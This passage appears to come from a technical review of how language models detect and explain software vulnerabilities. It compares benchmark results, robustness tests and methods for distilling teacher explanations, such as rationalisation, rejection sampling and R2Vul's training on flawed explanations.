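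| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 68.9 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 19.3 | 43.8 | 22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.3 | 9.4 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.4 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Average | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

With the basic prompt, the average fell by 26.7 percentage points, which is half of the original score. (Lu and colleagues write "26.7%", but their figures show they mean points.) With the guided prompt, it fell by 14.5 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4's score rose, and only with the guided prompt. Lu and colleagues found that it had recognised the inserted changes, and suspect that its training covered such tricks. The model also flagged more code than before, which raised its recall from 52% to 79% and lowered its precision from 51% to 46%.

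Some models regained much of their lost performance with the guided prompt, which specified the type of weakness to look for. On the rewritten programs, Grok 4 scored 23.6 with the basic prompt and 72.6 with the guided one. It could evidently still follow much of the altered code, so its main difficulty was probably picking out the real flaw among other suspicious features.

Reliance on superficial features is only one possible cause of a drop in this test, though Lu and colleagues argue that it must be the cause because the flaw itself never changed. Inserted code makes a program longer and gives the model more to rule out, which would also slow down a careful human reader. The models may also have seen the original Juliet programs in training, in which case rewriting the programs would remove the benefit of having memorised them. Results for each type of transformation would help separate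 these explanations, but the published averages combine the types.

### The same false alarm from six models

If models react to the general look of code, different models should raise the same false alarms. Hu and colleagues compared six models on 1,468 functions that all of them analysed. All six called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, but they all missed the vulnerability in only 37 functions. Hu and colleagues conclude that a familiar dangerous structure triggers a premature verdict, and that the models then produce steps to justify it.

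Their comparison with the source found a reasoning error in 98% of the 103 cases. The most common error, in 82% of them, was a conflict between the recorded steps and the verdict. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because roughly 60% of all records, including those with correct verdicts, had the same kind of conflict.

The models also repeated their mistakes on repaired code. In 56.9% of 777 pairs of flawed and repaired code, the records for both versions contained a conflict between steps and verdict, compared with about 38% expected if the mistakes on the two versions were unrelated. In 32.3% of pairs, the errors were identical throughout. A model that responded to the flaw should have treated the two versions differently. But any reader who misunderstood a line that the repair didn't change would repeat the mistake, whether or not a familiar pattern had caused it.

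Missing code could explain some of the shared false alarms too. If the check that makes a function safe is in a caller that none of the models can see, all six may reasonably suspect a flaw. Memorised training data is a less likely explanation, because Hu and colleagues added vulnerabilities that postdated the models' training and found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors.

### Losing track of connections

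An invented data flow is a claim that two parts of a program are connected when they are not. In *SV-TrustEval-C*, Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test models, most of them from 2024, directly for this error. One question asks whether changing the variable `data` could affect a later call to `LoadLibraryA` directly, through a condition that controls the call, or not at all. A program derived the correct answers from graphs of the code's data flow and control flow, so grading required no judgement. The full test has 9,401 questions based on 377 Juliet files, including some about how changes affect security.

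Several of the smaller models tended to treat everything in a piece of code as connected. CodeGemma 7B was wrong on all 1,058 data-flow questions where there was no connection, but right on 74% of those where the connection was one step long. A model with this bias could describe a data flow from almost any source to almost any sink.

Larger models were better at recognising unconnected code but had trouble with longer chains. On control-flow questions, GPT-4 Turbo was right 74% of the time when there was no connection, 81% for one-step connections, 16% for two steps and 6% for three. Llama 3.1 405B showed much the same decline. On data-flow questions, both models did better on three-step connections than on two-step ones, though there were only 62 three-step questions.

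The researchers also put vulnerable code on branches that could never run. Many models still answered "unsafe", as one would expect if they reacted to dangerous code without checking whether the program could reach it.

These models had to choose an option within 50 tokens, which left little room for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also left out OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, because it was expensive and slow. Their results may therefore be weak evidence about current models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that the models in its preliminary study made almost no errors about local program structure, and it calls their mistakes "judgements, not misreadings".

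A second recent study supports this for at least one model. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 describe functions from seven angles, such as data flow, memory access and object lifetimes, without saying whether the functions were safe. Two reviewers checked 210 of the descriptions, covering 30 functions. One rated 205 fully correct and the other 209. A smaller model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did much worse, with 122 and 138 rated fully correct.

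Accurate descriptions did not lead GPT-5.4 to better verdicts. On a separate test of 526 functions, its accuracy was 68.3% from the code alone and 65.4% when it also received its own descriptions. In one example, a function from the emulator QEMU reads an array with no visible bounds check on the index. GPT-5.4's description mentioned the missing check, but the model classified the function as safe when given only the code.

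Models still misread code, particularly in larger and more complicated programs. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traced some false alarms to models that could not recover the order of execution in complex control structures, and others to hallucinated readings of the code. One of its examples involves two functions that no single build of the program can call together. The study's tools included the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which averaged about 21 and 32 tool calls per reported warning, respectively. Hu and colleagues also found that the functions in which models left out steps had 1.66 times as many loops as functions without reasoning errors.

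### The reward for guessing

None of this explains why a model that lacks the relevant code does not report that the code is missing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general answer in two parts, one for each stage of training.

The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model's own probabilities can serve as such a judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever its probability is above a threshold. They prove that, approximately,

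error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

The approximation holds when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning they match how often things occur in the training text. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model will judge them badly and therefore also write falsehoods. In the standard example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

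If a model has never seen a function, it cannot work out from the visible code what the function does, much as it cannot work out a stranger's birthday. A misread condition is a different kind of error, because the answer is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors of this second kind to a model that is poor at the task. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model or more reasoning may fix such errors.

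The other part of their account concerns later training and testing, where most scoring gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. Guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better choice. Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. A guess then earns

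*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that can't tell whether a function is vulnerable would lose four points on average by tossing a coin.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's changes to a program pass its tests. This is the paper's closest link to code analysis, and it includes no experiment on explanations of code.

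Tests of vulnerability detection often score answers in the same way. *SV-TrustEval-C* offered "Do Not Know" as an option when it asked whether code was vulnerable, but counted that answer as a false alarm if the code was safe. Several small models did not use the option and called nearly all the code vulnerable. GPT-4 Turbo and the Llama models often chose "unknown" when the task was to repair a flaw, although that answer scored no points. Trad and colleagues asked models for a verdict on code and repeated the request if an answer contained no yes-or-no decision.

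A general pressure to answer also does not determine which answer a model gives. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 both had to decide without seeing the surrounding code. Gemini leaned towards flagging functions, marking 95% of the vulnerable ones and 60% of the safe ones, while GPT-5.4 leaned the other way, marking 46% and 8.5%. Training that rewards only the verdict may add to this pressure, as may giving a model the correct answer before it writes its explanation.

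The most relevant evidence on code comes from Trad and colleagues, who told GPT-5.4 to describe code without giving a verdict and to list unavailable information, such as what callers guarantee, as missing context. Nearly all the descriptions were accurate, as the incentive account would predict. But Trad and colleagues did not have reviewers grade explanations that the same model wrote to support a verdict, so the accuracy may have had little to do with the freedom to leave questions open. It is also easier to be right that no check is visible in a function than that an attacker can exploit its absence.

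## What happens when the teacher is shown the answer

Developers who build training data for vulnerability detectors usually start from flaws already found and fixed, so they know the right verdict, the type of weakness and the repair. In rationalisation, they show these facts to the teacher and ask for an explanation that fits them. In rejection sampling, they ask the teacher for several answers without showing it the facts, which they use only to decide which answers to keep. The choice of method affects what the student learns, even when every explanation reaches the right verdict.

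### Two ways to get an explanation

Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, compared the two methods on one collection of C and C++ functions. Their rejection sampling had four steps:

1. They gave the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, a function with some related code and asked it to find and explain any vulnerabilities. The student later gets the same prompt.
2. The teacher answered eight times.
3. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each answer with the CVE description, the developer's message about the fix, and the patch. For vulnerable code, an answer had to give the right cause. For repaired code, it had to recognise that the old flaw was gone.
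4. Functions with at least one passing answer went into the training set, and the rest dropped out.

For rationalisation, the teacher received the reference material from step 3 at the start, along with the CWE number and a label stating whether the code came from before or after the patch. It then wrote an explanation that led to the verdict on the label. With either method, the trained student receives only the code.

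### Why developers show the answer

Rejection sampling loses the hard cases, so the training set fills up with flaws that the teacher already finds easy. If a teacher finds a flaw in a share *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 99.6% for a flaw it finds half the time, 34% for one it finds one time in twenty, and 8% for one it finds one time in a hundred.

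Many real flaws are hard for DeepSeek-R1 to find. Li, Yu and Wang's test set pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, and DeepSeek-R1 judged both versions correctly at least once in eight attempts for only 42% of the pairs. In 69% of its attempts it did not find the flaw in either version, so it was wrong only about the vulnerable one. If it does about as well on the training functions, most of the functions that drop out will be vulnerable.

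*VulnLLM-R* (2025), which trains a small model to detect vulnerabilities, faced the same shortage. It discarded traces with wrong final answers, which left far fewer examples, and then sent the failed cases back to the teacher for correction.

Rationalisation avoids the shortage because a teacher can explain a flaw it would never have found. The facts it is given also keep its explanation on the right bug. In the earlier cache example, a teacher shown a patch that moves the `audit_log` call above the frees would be unlikely to blame `cache_remove`. Li, Yu and Wang acknowledge both advantages and write that two earlier systems, R2Vul and ReVD, used rationalisation because correct traces were so hard to collect by sampling.

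### The "blind audit" prompt

A student will never have the answer, so a trace that refers to the patch is a poor example for it. Li, Yu and Wang tried to prevent such references in their rationalisation prompt, where they describe the reference material as a confidential answer key and tell the teacher to simulate a "Blind Audit". The teacher must read the code, check the label, consult the key silently, and then argue for the known result from the visible code alone. It must not mention a CVE, a commit, a patch or a fix, use phrases such as "As seen in the diff", or make up outside details such as the date of an attack.

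The teacher's analysis cannot change the verdict, because code from before the patch is labelled vulnerable and code from after it is labelled safe. For repaired code, the teacher also has to point out the check or other logic that prevents the flaw. A real auditor would have to search for it, but the teacher can copy its location from the patch.

These rules apply to the teacher's final output, but DeepSeek-R1 first generates a long reasoning trace, which can mention the answer key and include reasoning about how to hide it. Li, Yu and Wang evidently found such leaks, because they tried to fix the problem by deleting the traces and training a student only on answers free of the reference information.

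### What the students learned

The student was the small model Qwen3-4B. Li, Yu and Wang split their data by date, with 15,594 functions for training and 1,970 for testing. The student attempted the pair test eight times for each pair of functions. To pass, it again had to give the right cause for the vulnerable version, but reports of other flaws in the repaired version did not count against it.

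The student trained by rejection sampling succeeded about three times as often as the one trained on rationalised traces (a relative improvement of 201.7%), even though rejection sampling throws away some functions.

The rationalisation student also cited CVE numbers and types of vulnerability that had no basis in the code, although the test prompts contained nothing else. Li, Yu and Wang conclude that it had memorised facts about vulnerabilities from its training data instead of learning to work them out. They do not report how often this happened, so it's unclear how much of the gap it explains.

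Deleting the teacher's reasoning traces raised the success rate by 37.0% in relative terms, but it remained far below that of rejection sampling. The answers alone may also have been poor training data, even without any explicit reference to the answer key. However, a student trained without the traces no longer reasons before it answers, which may have lowered its score regardless of the quality of the answers.

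In a separate table, Li, Yu and Wang give absolute scores for Qwen3-4B before and after different kinds of training. They also trained it with the R2Vul and ReVD methods.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Successful attempts | Pairs with a success in eight attempts | Attempts with both versions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 7.45% | 22.23% | 3.76% |
| Rejection sampling | 14.95% | 34.62% | 2.97% |
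| R2Vul's method | 5.36% | 25.99% | 7.96% |
| ReVD's method | 4.63% | 23.25% | 14.81% |

If the rejection-sampling student in the direct comparison is the one that scored 14.95%, the rationalisation student must have scored about 5.0%, and about 6.8% without the traces. The original model scored 7.45%, so the training would have made it worse in both cases.

The students trained with R2Vul's and ReVD's methods also did worse than the original model on single attempts. The ReVD student got both versions wrong, missing the flaw in the vulnerable code and reporting it in the repaired code, about three times as often as it got both right. But over eight attempts, both students solved slightly more pairs than the original model, so they had not simply lost the ability to find flaws. Li, Yu and Wang blame rationalisation for the low scores. *VulInstruct* (2025) also finds that ReVD's explanations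 are often too imprecise to identify a root cause. But R2Vul and ReVD add a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, so their results are weaker evidence about rationalisation than the direct comparison.

Even the direct comparison changes more than whether the teacher saw the answer. Li, Yu and Wang describe the GPT-OSS-120B check only for rejection sampling, so they seem to have compared filtered traces from rejection sampling with unfiltered rationalised traces. They suggest filtering rationalised traces as a possible remedy but did not test it. They also used only one small student model and only C and C++ code.

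### How a true explanation can teach invention

A rationalised explanation may be entirely true and still be a bad training example, because the student has less information than the teacher had. The teacher is given both the code *c* and the answer *a*, and picks each token *t*ᵢ from the distribution *p*(*t*ᵢ | *c*, *a*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁). The student is trained to predict the same token without *a*, from *p*(*t*ᵢ | *c*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁).

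This makes little difference for a token that follows from the code, such as the name of the variable being copied. But a CVE number cannot be worked out from the code, so the student can only learn that such numbers tend to appear at that point in an explanation. Given new code, it produces a number that looks right. Kalai and colleagues describe the same problem with birthdays.

The PJSIP flaw described earlier, in which a caller moves a pointer past the end of a text, shows how this could happen with a claim about behaviour. Li, Yu and Wang's data includes the functions that each function calls, but not its callers. A teacher given the CVE description could correctly write that a caller may move the pointer past the end. A student trained on that sentence without the callers' code could learn to make claims about callers whenever a function reads through a pointer.

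Repaired code could similarly teach students to invent sanitisers. The teacher always cites a check that makes the code safe, which it can identify because the patch added it. A student may learn to credit some nearby check whenever it classifies code as safe. Li, Yu and Wang did not test for either habit.

### The same effect in mathematics

The cleanest test of showing a teacher the answer comes from outside vulnerability detection. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, while the other also gave the answer and required reasoning that arrived at it. Unlike Li, Yu and Wang, they applied the same filter to both sets of traces, keeping only those with the correct final answer. They then trained two copies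 of the same model, one on each set.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1%, compared with 95.2% for the original model. The copy trained on traces written towards a known answer scored 78.9%, 16.2 points lower than the first copy. The gap was zero on the easiest problems and about 20 points on the hardest. On AIME, a more difficult competition, the gap was 27.2 points, though that test had only 60 problems.

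Traces from a teacher that had been shown the answer were usually shorter, so Lee and colleagues cut the other traces to match and trained again. The score stayed at 95.0%, which rules out length as the cause.

Much of the damage came from traces that stated the answer early. Lee and colleagues separated the 438 traces that stated the answer in their first fifth from the 497 that did not. A model trained on the early group scored 64.2%, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. When they deleted from each early trace the single line where the answer first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text, the early group's score rose to 88.8%.

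The wording of the prompt mattered more than whether the teacher saw the answer. When Lee and colleagues showed the teacher the answer but told it to derive the result before stating it, the trained model scored 90.7%. They describe this as recovering about two-thirds of the loss, but by their figures it is 11.8 of the 16.2 points, which is closer to three-quarters. Two more neutral instructions, also with the answer visible, left losses of only 1.3 and 0.7 points. The "blind audit" prompt combines elements of both approaches, because the teacher must argue step by step from the code but reach a finding it already has.

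Students can also copy a teacher's references to material the students have never seen. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes mathematics students whose teacher could see the solutions while working. When later tested on the questions alone, some of the students wrote phrases like "the given solution". The invented CVE numbers look like another case of this.

### How far the mathematics results apply to code

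Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with programming tasks. They showed the teacher a reference solution and kept only traces that led to a program that passed its tests. The models trained on these traces lost 9.5 and 9.2 points on two code-writing benchmarks. Their scores did not fall on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, which require little derivation.

Explaining a vulnerability resembles both kinds of task, because the verdict is a choice between two options but the cause has to be derived. Rationalisation might therefore damage explanations more than verdicts, and a test that scored only verdicts could then miss much of the harm. This is still a guess, because nobody has yet run Lee and colleagues' experiment on explanations of existing code.

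Rationalised traces can still help weaker models, which have more to gain from training. This matters for developers who are short of traces. A distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 79.6% to 89.7% on MATH-500 when trained on traces written without the answer, and to 82.4% when trained on traces written towards it. Rationalised traces did not help Qwen3-8B.

Lee and colleagues also tested showing the teacher the answer only for problems it had failed to solve, as the self-taught reasoner (STaR), a method from 2022, does. Adding the resulting traces lowered the score by 4.0 points compared with leaving them out. If the same holds for vulnerabilities, filling the gaps in a training set this way would do more harm than good.

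### When the answer is wrong

In *One Student, Many Teachers*, a paper on distillation outside code security, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a teacher shown the correct answer tends to justify it instead of deriving it. They consider the problem worst when the answer is short, because the teacher then has no intermediate steps to follow and makes up a derivation that reaches the answer. A teacher that works this way may also justify a wrong answer without detecting the error.

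Wrong answers are a practical risk in vulnerability data, because developers take the answers from public records. A teacher shown one of the fake SQLite advisories described earlier might well write a convincing explanation of a memory leak that does not exist. Rejection sampling gives some protection, because a teacher that sees only the code is unlikely to come up with the same imaginary flaw. A false record will therefore usually produce no training example.

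### Where rationalised traces have helped

*Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (Putra, Saputra and colleagues, 2026) reports that rationalised traces improved a student's explanations. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, and security firms publish detailed audits of them. Putra and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter teacher the code of each vulnerable contract and the auditors' explanation, and had it write five versions of the reasoning. They then trained the student, Qwen3-4B, on this reasoning and the auditors' text.

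A language model compared the student's explanations with the auditors' for 144 test cases. It rated 25.7% of them as matching when the student had trained on the teacher's reasoning, and 11.1% when it had trained on the auditors' text alone. A separate step that cross-checks several draft explanations raised the share to 43.8%.

This student had an easier task than the one in *From SFT to RL*. It explained only code already known to be vulnerable, so it had part of the answer the teacher was shown. Putra and colleagues also did not try traces from a teacher that had not seen the auditors' explanation. Their result is good evidence that rationalised reasoning can be better than none, but it does not show whether rejection sampling would have done better still.

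### Showing the teacher less

Some researchers give the teacher only a hint. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li and colleagues trained a small model to investigate functions by querying a code property graph, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the teacher. They expected that a teacher shown the full CVE description or the patched lines would justify a known conclusion, and that a teacher with no help would waste most of its attempts. They therefore revealed only the CWE number, such as CWE-22, for vulnerable functions and nothing for safe ones.

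The teacher still had to find the flaw and collect the evidence with its own queries. Before it could call a function vulnerable, it had to run at least one query that might prove it wrong. For example, it could search for a sanitiser on the suspected path. Li and colleagues then discarded traces with the wrong verdict and traces that cited parts of the program that did not exist or were too far from the patched function. They also removed the hint from the student's prompts.

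Only vulnerable functions have a CWE number to give as a hint, so a teacher that receives one can guess the verdict before reading any code. The number doesn't reveal where the flaw is or how it works, the parts of an explanation that models most need to get right. After training on these traces, the student judged both versions of a pair correctly 26.4% of the time, up from 6.6%. Much of that gain probably came from learning to use the graph, which the untrained model never used. Li and colleagues do not report results without the hint or with the full answer, so the hint's contribution is unknown.

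Another approach is to show the teacher everything and reject traces that stick too closely to it. Lu and colleagues did this when they built training data from their reference accounts of 4,998 vulnerabilities. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its traces with the reference account as a guide. They rejected any trace that used explicit terms from the account or was too close to it in meaning. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Security experts set the limit at 0.8 after looking at a trial sample. Lu and colleagues gave the teacher three more tries at a rejected trace before dropping the case.

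The final set kept more than 80% of both the vulnerable functions (4,041) and the repaired ones (4,116), even though Lu and colleagues lost some more when they converted the traces into graphs of linked reasoning steps. Two of the team reviewed 200 of these graphs and found none that misrepresented the vulnerability.

The similarity limit is a rough test of whether a teacher has copied. An explanation the teacher worked out itself should also resemble a correct account of the same bug, so the filter may discard some of the best traces. A teacher can also pass the filter by justifying the known answer in different words. The filter ignores where the answer appears in a trace, which made a large difference in the mathematics experiment.

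Even so, an 8-billion-parameter student trained on this data and then with reinforcement learning reached a reasoning F1 of 78.9% with the guided prompt, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 76.1%. A student can therefore still perform well after training on traces from a teacher that saw the answer, though the reinforcement learning may have offset some of the harm from those traces.

Developers can also change what they tell the teacher to do with the answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) does this for questions about a set of documents. When a student's draft reaches the wrong conclusion, the teacher receives the draft, the documents and the correct answer, labelled in the prompt as "a checking hint, not evidence". The teacher has to rebuild the argument from the documents alone and must not invent facts to support the answer. For code, this rule would forbid a claim about a caller that appears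 only in the CVE description. A teacher that can't find support in the code might still break the rule to complete the task.

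## What small models learn from flawed explanations

False claims can enter training data even when the teacher model isn't given the answer. A teacher that misinterprets a function may still reach the right verdict, and a filter that compares only verdicts will keep its flawed trace. It is harder to tell whether the student model repeats the false claim, because most tests score only the student's verdicts.

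### How training copies a false claim

The fine-tuning loss described earlier rewards the student for predicting the teacher's words, whether or not they describe the code correctly. For example, when *VulnLLM-R* trains its student on an agent's recorded investigations, it computes the loss only on the tokens the teacher wrote, leaving out the prompt and the results of tool calls.

The verdict is a small part of what the student model has to predict. In a 400-token explanation, a one-token verdict contributes one term to the loss, while a 20-token sentence about an invented check contributes 20.

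Regular mistakes should pass to the student more easily than random ones. Suppose many training functions call something named `clean_path`, and in a share *q* of these cases the teacher writes that the call sanitises the input. If nothing else in the code helps to predict this claim, and the student gives it probability *p*, the average loss is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If the teacher makes the claim 90% of the time, the student learns to make it about 90% of the time, even if it is true in only half of the cases. A one-off invention gives the student nothing to apply to new code, although the student may memorise it.

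### What a filter on the answer lets through

A filter that checks the verdict, or even both the verdict and the CWE number, would keep the explanation that wrongly blamed `cache_remove` in the earlier cache example. In the test by Lu and colleagues, a filter that checks only the verdict would have kept all 725 answers that gave the correct verdict but the wrong cause.

Such a filter works worst on difficult code. Suppose a teacher understands a function in a share *u* of its attempts, and otherwise tosses a coin for the verdict. Lucky guesses then make up (1 − *u*)/2 of all attempts, and correct verdicts make up *u* + (1 − *u*)/2. The share of passing traces with a wrong explanation is therefore

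(1 − *u*)/(1 + *u*).

If the teacher guesses by coin toss whenever it doesn't understand a function, lucky guesses make up 25% of its correct answers for a function it understands 60% of the time, and about 90% for one it understands 5% of the time. More attempts don't lower this share for any one function, but they bring more of the difficult functions into the training set. Real teachers don't guess at random, and checking the CWE number makes lucky guesses rarer for vulnerable code, but safe code has no CWE number to check.

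Some developers filter a teacher model's reasoning by a substitute for correctness. In *SeCuRepair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model to repair vulnerabilities. Their teacher, GPT-5 mini, names the type of weakness, traces its cause, plans a repair and writes a patch. They keep the reasoning if the patch resembles the human one according to CodeBLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two pieces of code. They chose a similarity score because most collections of real vulnerabilities lack the tests needed to check a patch by running it.

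A patch that repairs nothing can still get a high CodeBLEU score. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured CodeBLEU between vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, and more than a third of the test samples scored above 0.95. If *SeCuRepair* compares whole functions, as its definition of the task suggests, a teacher could return one of these vulnerable functions almost unchanged and still score well. A sound repair written in a different style could score lower, and the filter does not check the reasoning in either case.

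Feng (2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, examined how filtering a teacher's answers affects a student's explanations, using restaurant reviews instead of code. The student, a model with 64 million parameters, had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim or was sufficient for a recommendation, and explain why. Feng used a statistical model to estimate which of 12,990 teacher answers contained the right decision, then kept 8,578 and gave more weight to those more likely to be right.

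The filtered student was 16.6 percentage points more accurate than one trained on all the answers, but it was also very cautious. It never correctly identified a refuted claim, and in two of three training runs it answered "not enough information" to all 167 claims in the test. Reviewers read 20 positive answers from each student and found unsupported material in all 20 from the filtered student and 19 from the unfiltered one. Feng calls this audit inconclusive because the samples were small and came from different questions, and because both students did so badly that any benefit of the filter would have been hard to see.

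### The VulnLLM-R recipe

*VulnLLM-R* is one of the more elaborate attempts to train a small vulnerability detector on filtered traces. Its student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its teachers are DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were both among the ten models that Lu and colleagues tested. The training data covers Python, C and C++, and the recipe has four steps:

1. Each teacher analyses each piece of code eight times.
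2. Of the traces with the correct final answer, the recipe keeps the shortest. It discards any that exceed 32,000 tokens together with the code.
3. If every attempt fails, the teachers try again with written advice on the type of weakness, which the paper calls a constitution. For path traversal (CWE-22), where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, the advice includes checking how the program normalises paths. The researchers wrote 73 constitutions for 19 types of weakness, and the new attempts go through the same filter.
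4. The student trains on the full traces and then on summaries of them by DeepSeek-R1. Its prompts leave out the advice.

The third step added about 30% more training data. It is milder than rationalisation, because the advice describes a type of weakness in general and doesn't reveal the flaw in a particular function. The filter still doesn't check whether the code normalises a path the way the trace describes. Choosing the shortest trace could also favour a lucky guess with a brief justification over a careful analysis.

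The researchers trained variants of the student to see which parts of the recipe helped.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Training with traces or on final answers alone | Traces gave better results, especially on types of weakness absent from training |
| Two teachers or one, with unfiltered traces | Two teachers gave better results |
| Filtered and corrected traces or raw ones | Filtered and corrected traces gave better results on every dataset |
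| With or without the final training on summaries | Summaries gave better results and made the student about 80% more efficient |

The third comparison supports removing traces with wrong answers, but it combines the filter with the correction step, so it can't show how much each contributed. The scores measure whether the student identified the right type of weakness, so a student could score higher while still explaining flaws wrongly.

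The finished student outperformed both teachers on every set of tasks. A student can therefore avoid some of its teachers' wrong verdicts, as one would expect when a filter removes them. The filter does not similarly protect the student from false steps in explanations that reach correct verdicts.

### Training against flawed explanations

*R2Vul* (Weyssow, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses flawed explanations as examples of what the student model should avoid. The teacher model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, writes two explanations of each function. For the "valid" explanation, it receives the correct label, along with the CWE and CVE details if the function is vulnerable. For the "flawed" one, the researchers swap the label, so the teacher generates an argument that a vulnerable function is safe or that a safe one is vulnerable.

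The student trains on both with a method called ORPO. Its loss is the usual fine-tuning loss on the valid explanation *y*⁺ plus 0.3 times

−log σ(log [odds(*y*⁺) / odds(*y*⁻)]),

where *y*⁻ is the flawed explanation, the odds of an explanation with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The extra term shrinks as the valid explanation becomes more likely relative to the flawed one.

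By this definition, a flawed explanation always has the wrong verdict. The student's negative examples do include invented sanitisers, because a teacher told to argue that a vulnerable function is safe may well make one up. But they never include a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. If an explanation labelled valid contains a false step, both parts of the loss make that step more likely.

The prompts make such steps likely. For a safe function, the teacher must identify features that contribute to its security, such as "robust validation mechanisms", even if the function has none. Also, "safe" usually means only that the developers did not change the function when they fixed a vulnerability.

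Even the example that Weyssow and colleagues use to illustrate a good explanation is partly wrong. In CVE-2023-1786, the program cloud-init wrote sensitive user data to its log. The teacher model's explanation correctly identifies the lines that log this data, but it also flags two lines that log the machine's ID and hostname. The developers kept those two lines in the repaired version. The explanation then lists the affected versions of cloud-init, which the student model could not infer from the code.

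The student's verdicts did improve. The table shows F1 scores on C code for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Student | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on valid explanations | Trained on valid and flawed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 73.5 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 73.9 | 70.8 | 76.8 |
| 7 billion | 73.9 | 71.3 | 76.8 |

On C code, training with only valid explanations gave worse results than training with none, but adding the flawed ones gave the best results of the three. The teacher scored at most 66.7 when it had to judge the same code without the answer. Adding flawed explanations also helped when vulnerabilities were rare. With ten safe Java functions for every vulnerable one, the 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on both kinds of explanation scored 39.2, compared with 35.4 for the version trained only on valid ones.

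These tests mostly require a model to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones, which is easier than telling a vulnerable function from its repaired version. On the pair test by Li, Yu and Wang, a student trained with R2Vul's method passed on fewer of its attempts than the original model did. The F1 scores are therefore good evidence that flawed examples help a student classify functions, but poor evidence that it understands the vulnerabilities.

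### Fine-tuning with and without explanations

Huang and colleagues tested how much the choice of safe code matters. They built two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions. One adds 19,418 repaired versions, and the other adds the same number of unrelated safe functions. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, once with verdicts alone and once with verdicts and explanations. The teacher model that wrote the explanations had access to the label, the CWE description and the developer's message about the fix.

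The results for Llama 3.1 8B are typical. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe functions that it flagged.

| Safe code in training | Safe code in the test | Verdicts only: recall / false alarms | With explanations: recall / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 85.0% / 23.7% | 67.2% / 30.2% |
| Unrelated | Repaired | 97.0% / 94.4% | 69.4% / 64.6% |
| Repaired | Repaired | 77.7% / 67.6% | 59.8% / 54.0% |

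The model trained on verdicts alone looked competent when the safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones. When it had to judge repaired versions of the vulnerable functions, it flagged almost everything as vulnerable. Huang and colleagues conclude that it had learned what vulnerable functions tend to look like instead of what makes them vulnerable. Training with explanations reduced the false alarms by about 30 points, but recall fell by almost as much.

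The gap between recall and false alarms is a better measure of whether the model can tell the versions apart. With explanations, the gap grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 points in the second row of the table. In the third row, where the model had trained on repaired code, the gap shrank from 10.0 to 5.9 points, and it also shrank for three of the other four models in that setting. Explanations therefore mostly made the models flag less code and did little to help them recognise a repair.

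Training with explanations made the models more stable. After changes that kept a program's behaviour the same, such as renaming its parameters, the F1 scores of models trained on verdicts alone fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points. For models trained with explanations, most drops were 1.1 points or less. But most of these models' scores were lower to begin with, so they had less room to fall.

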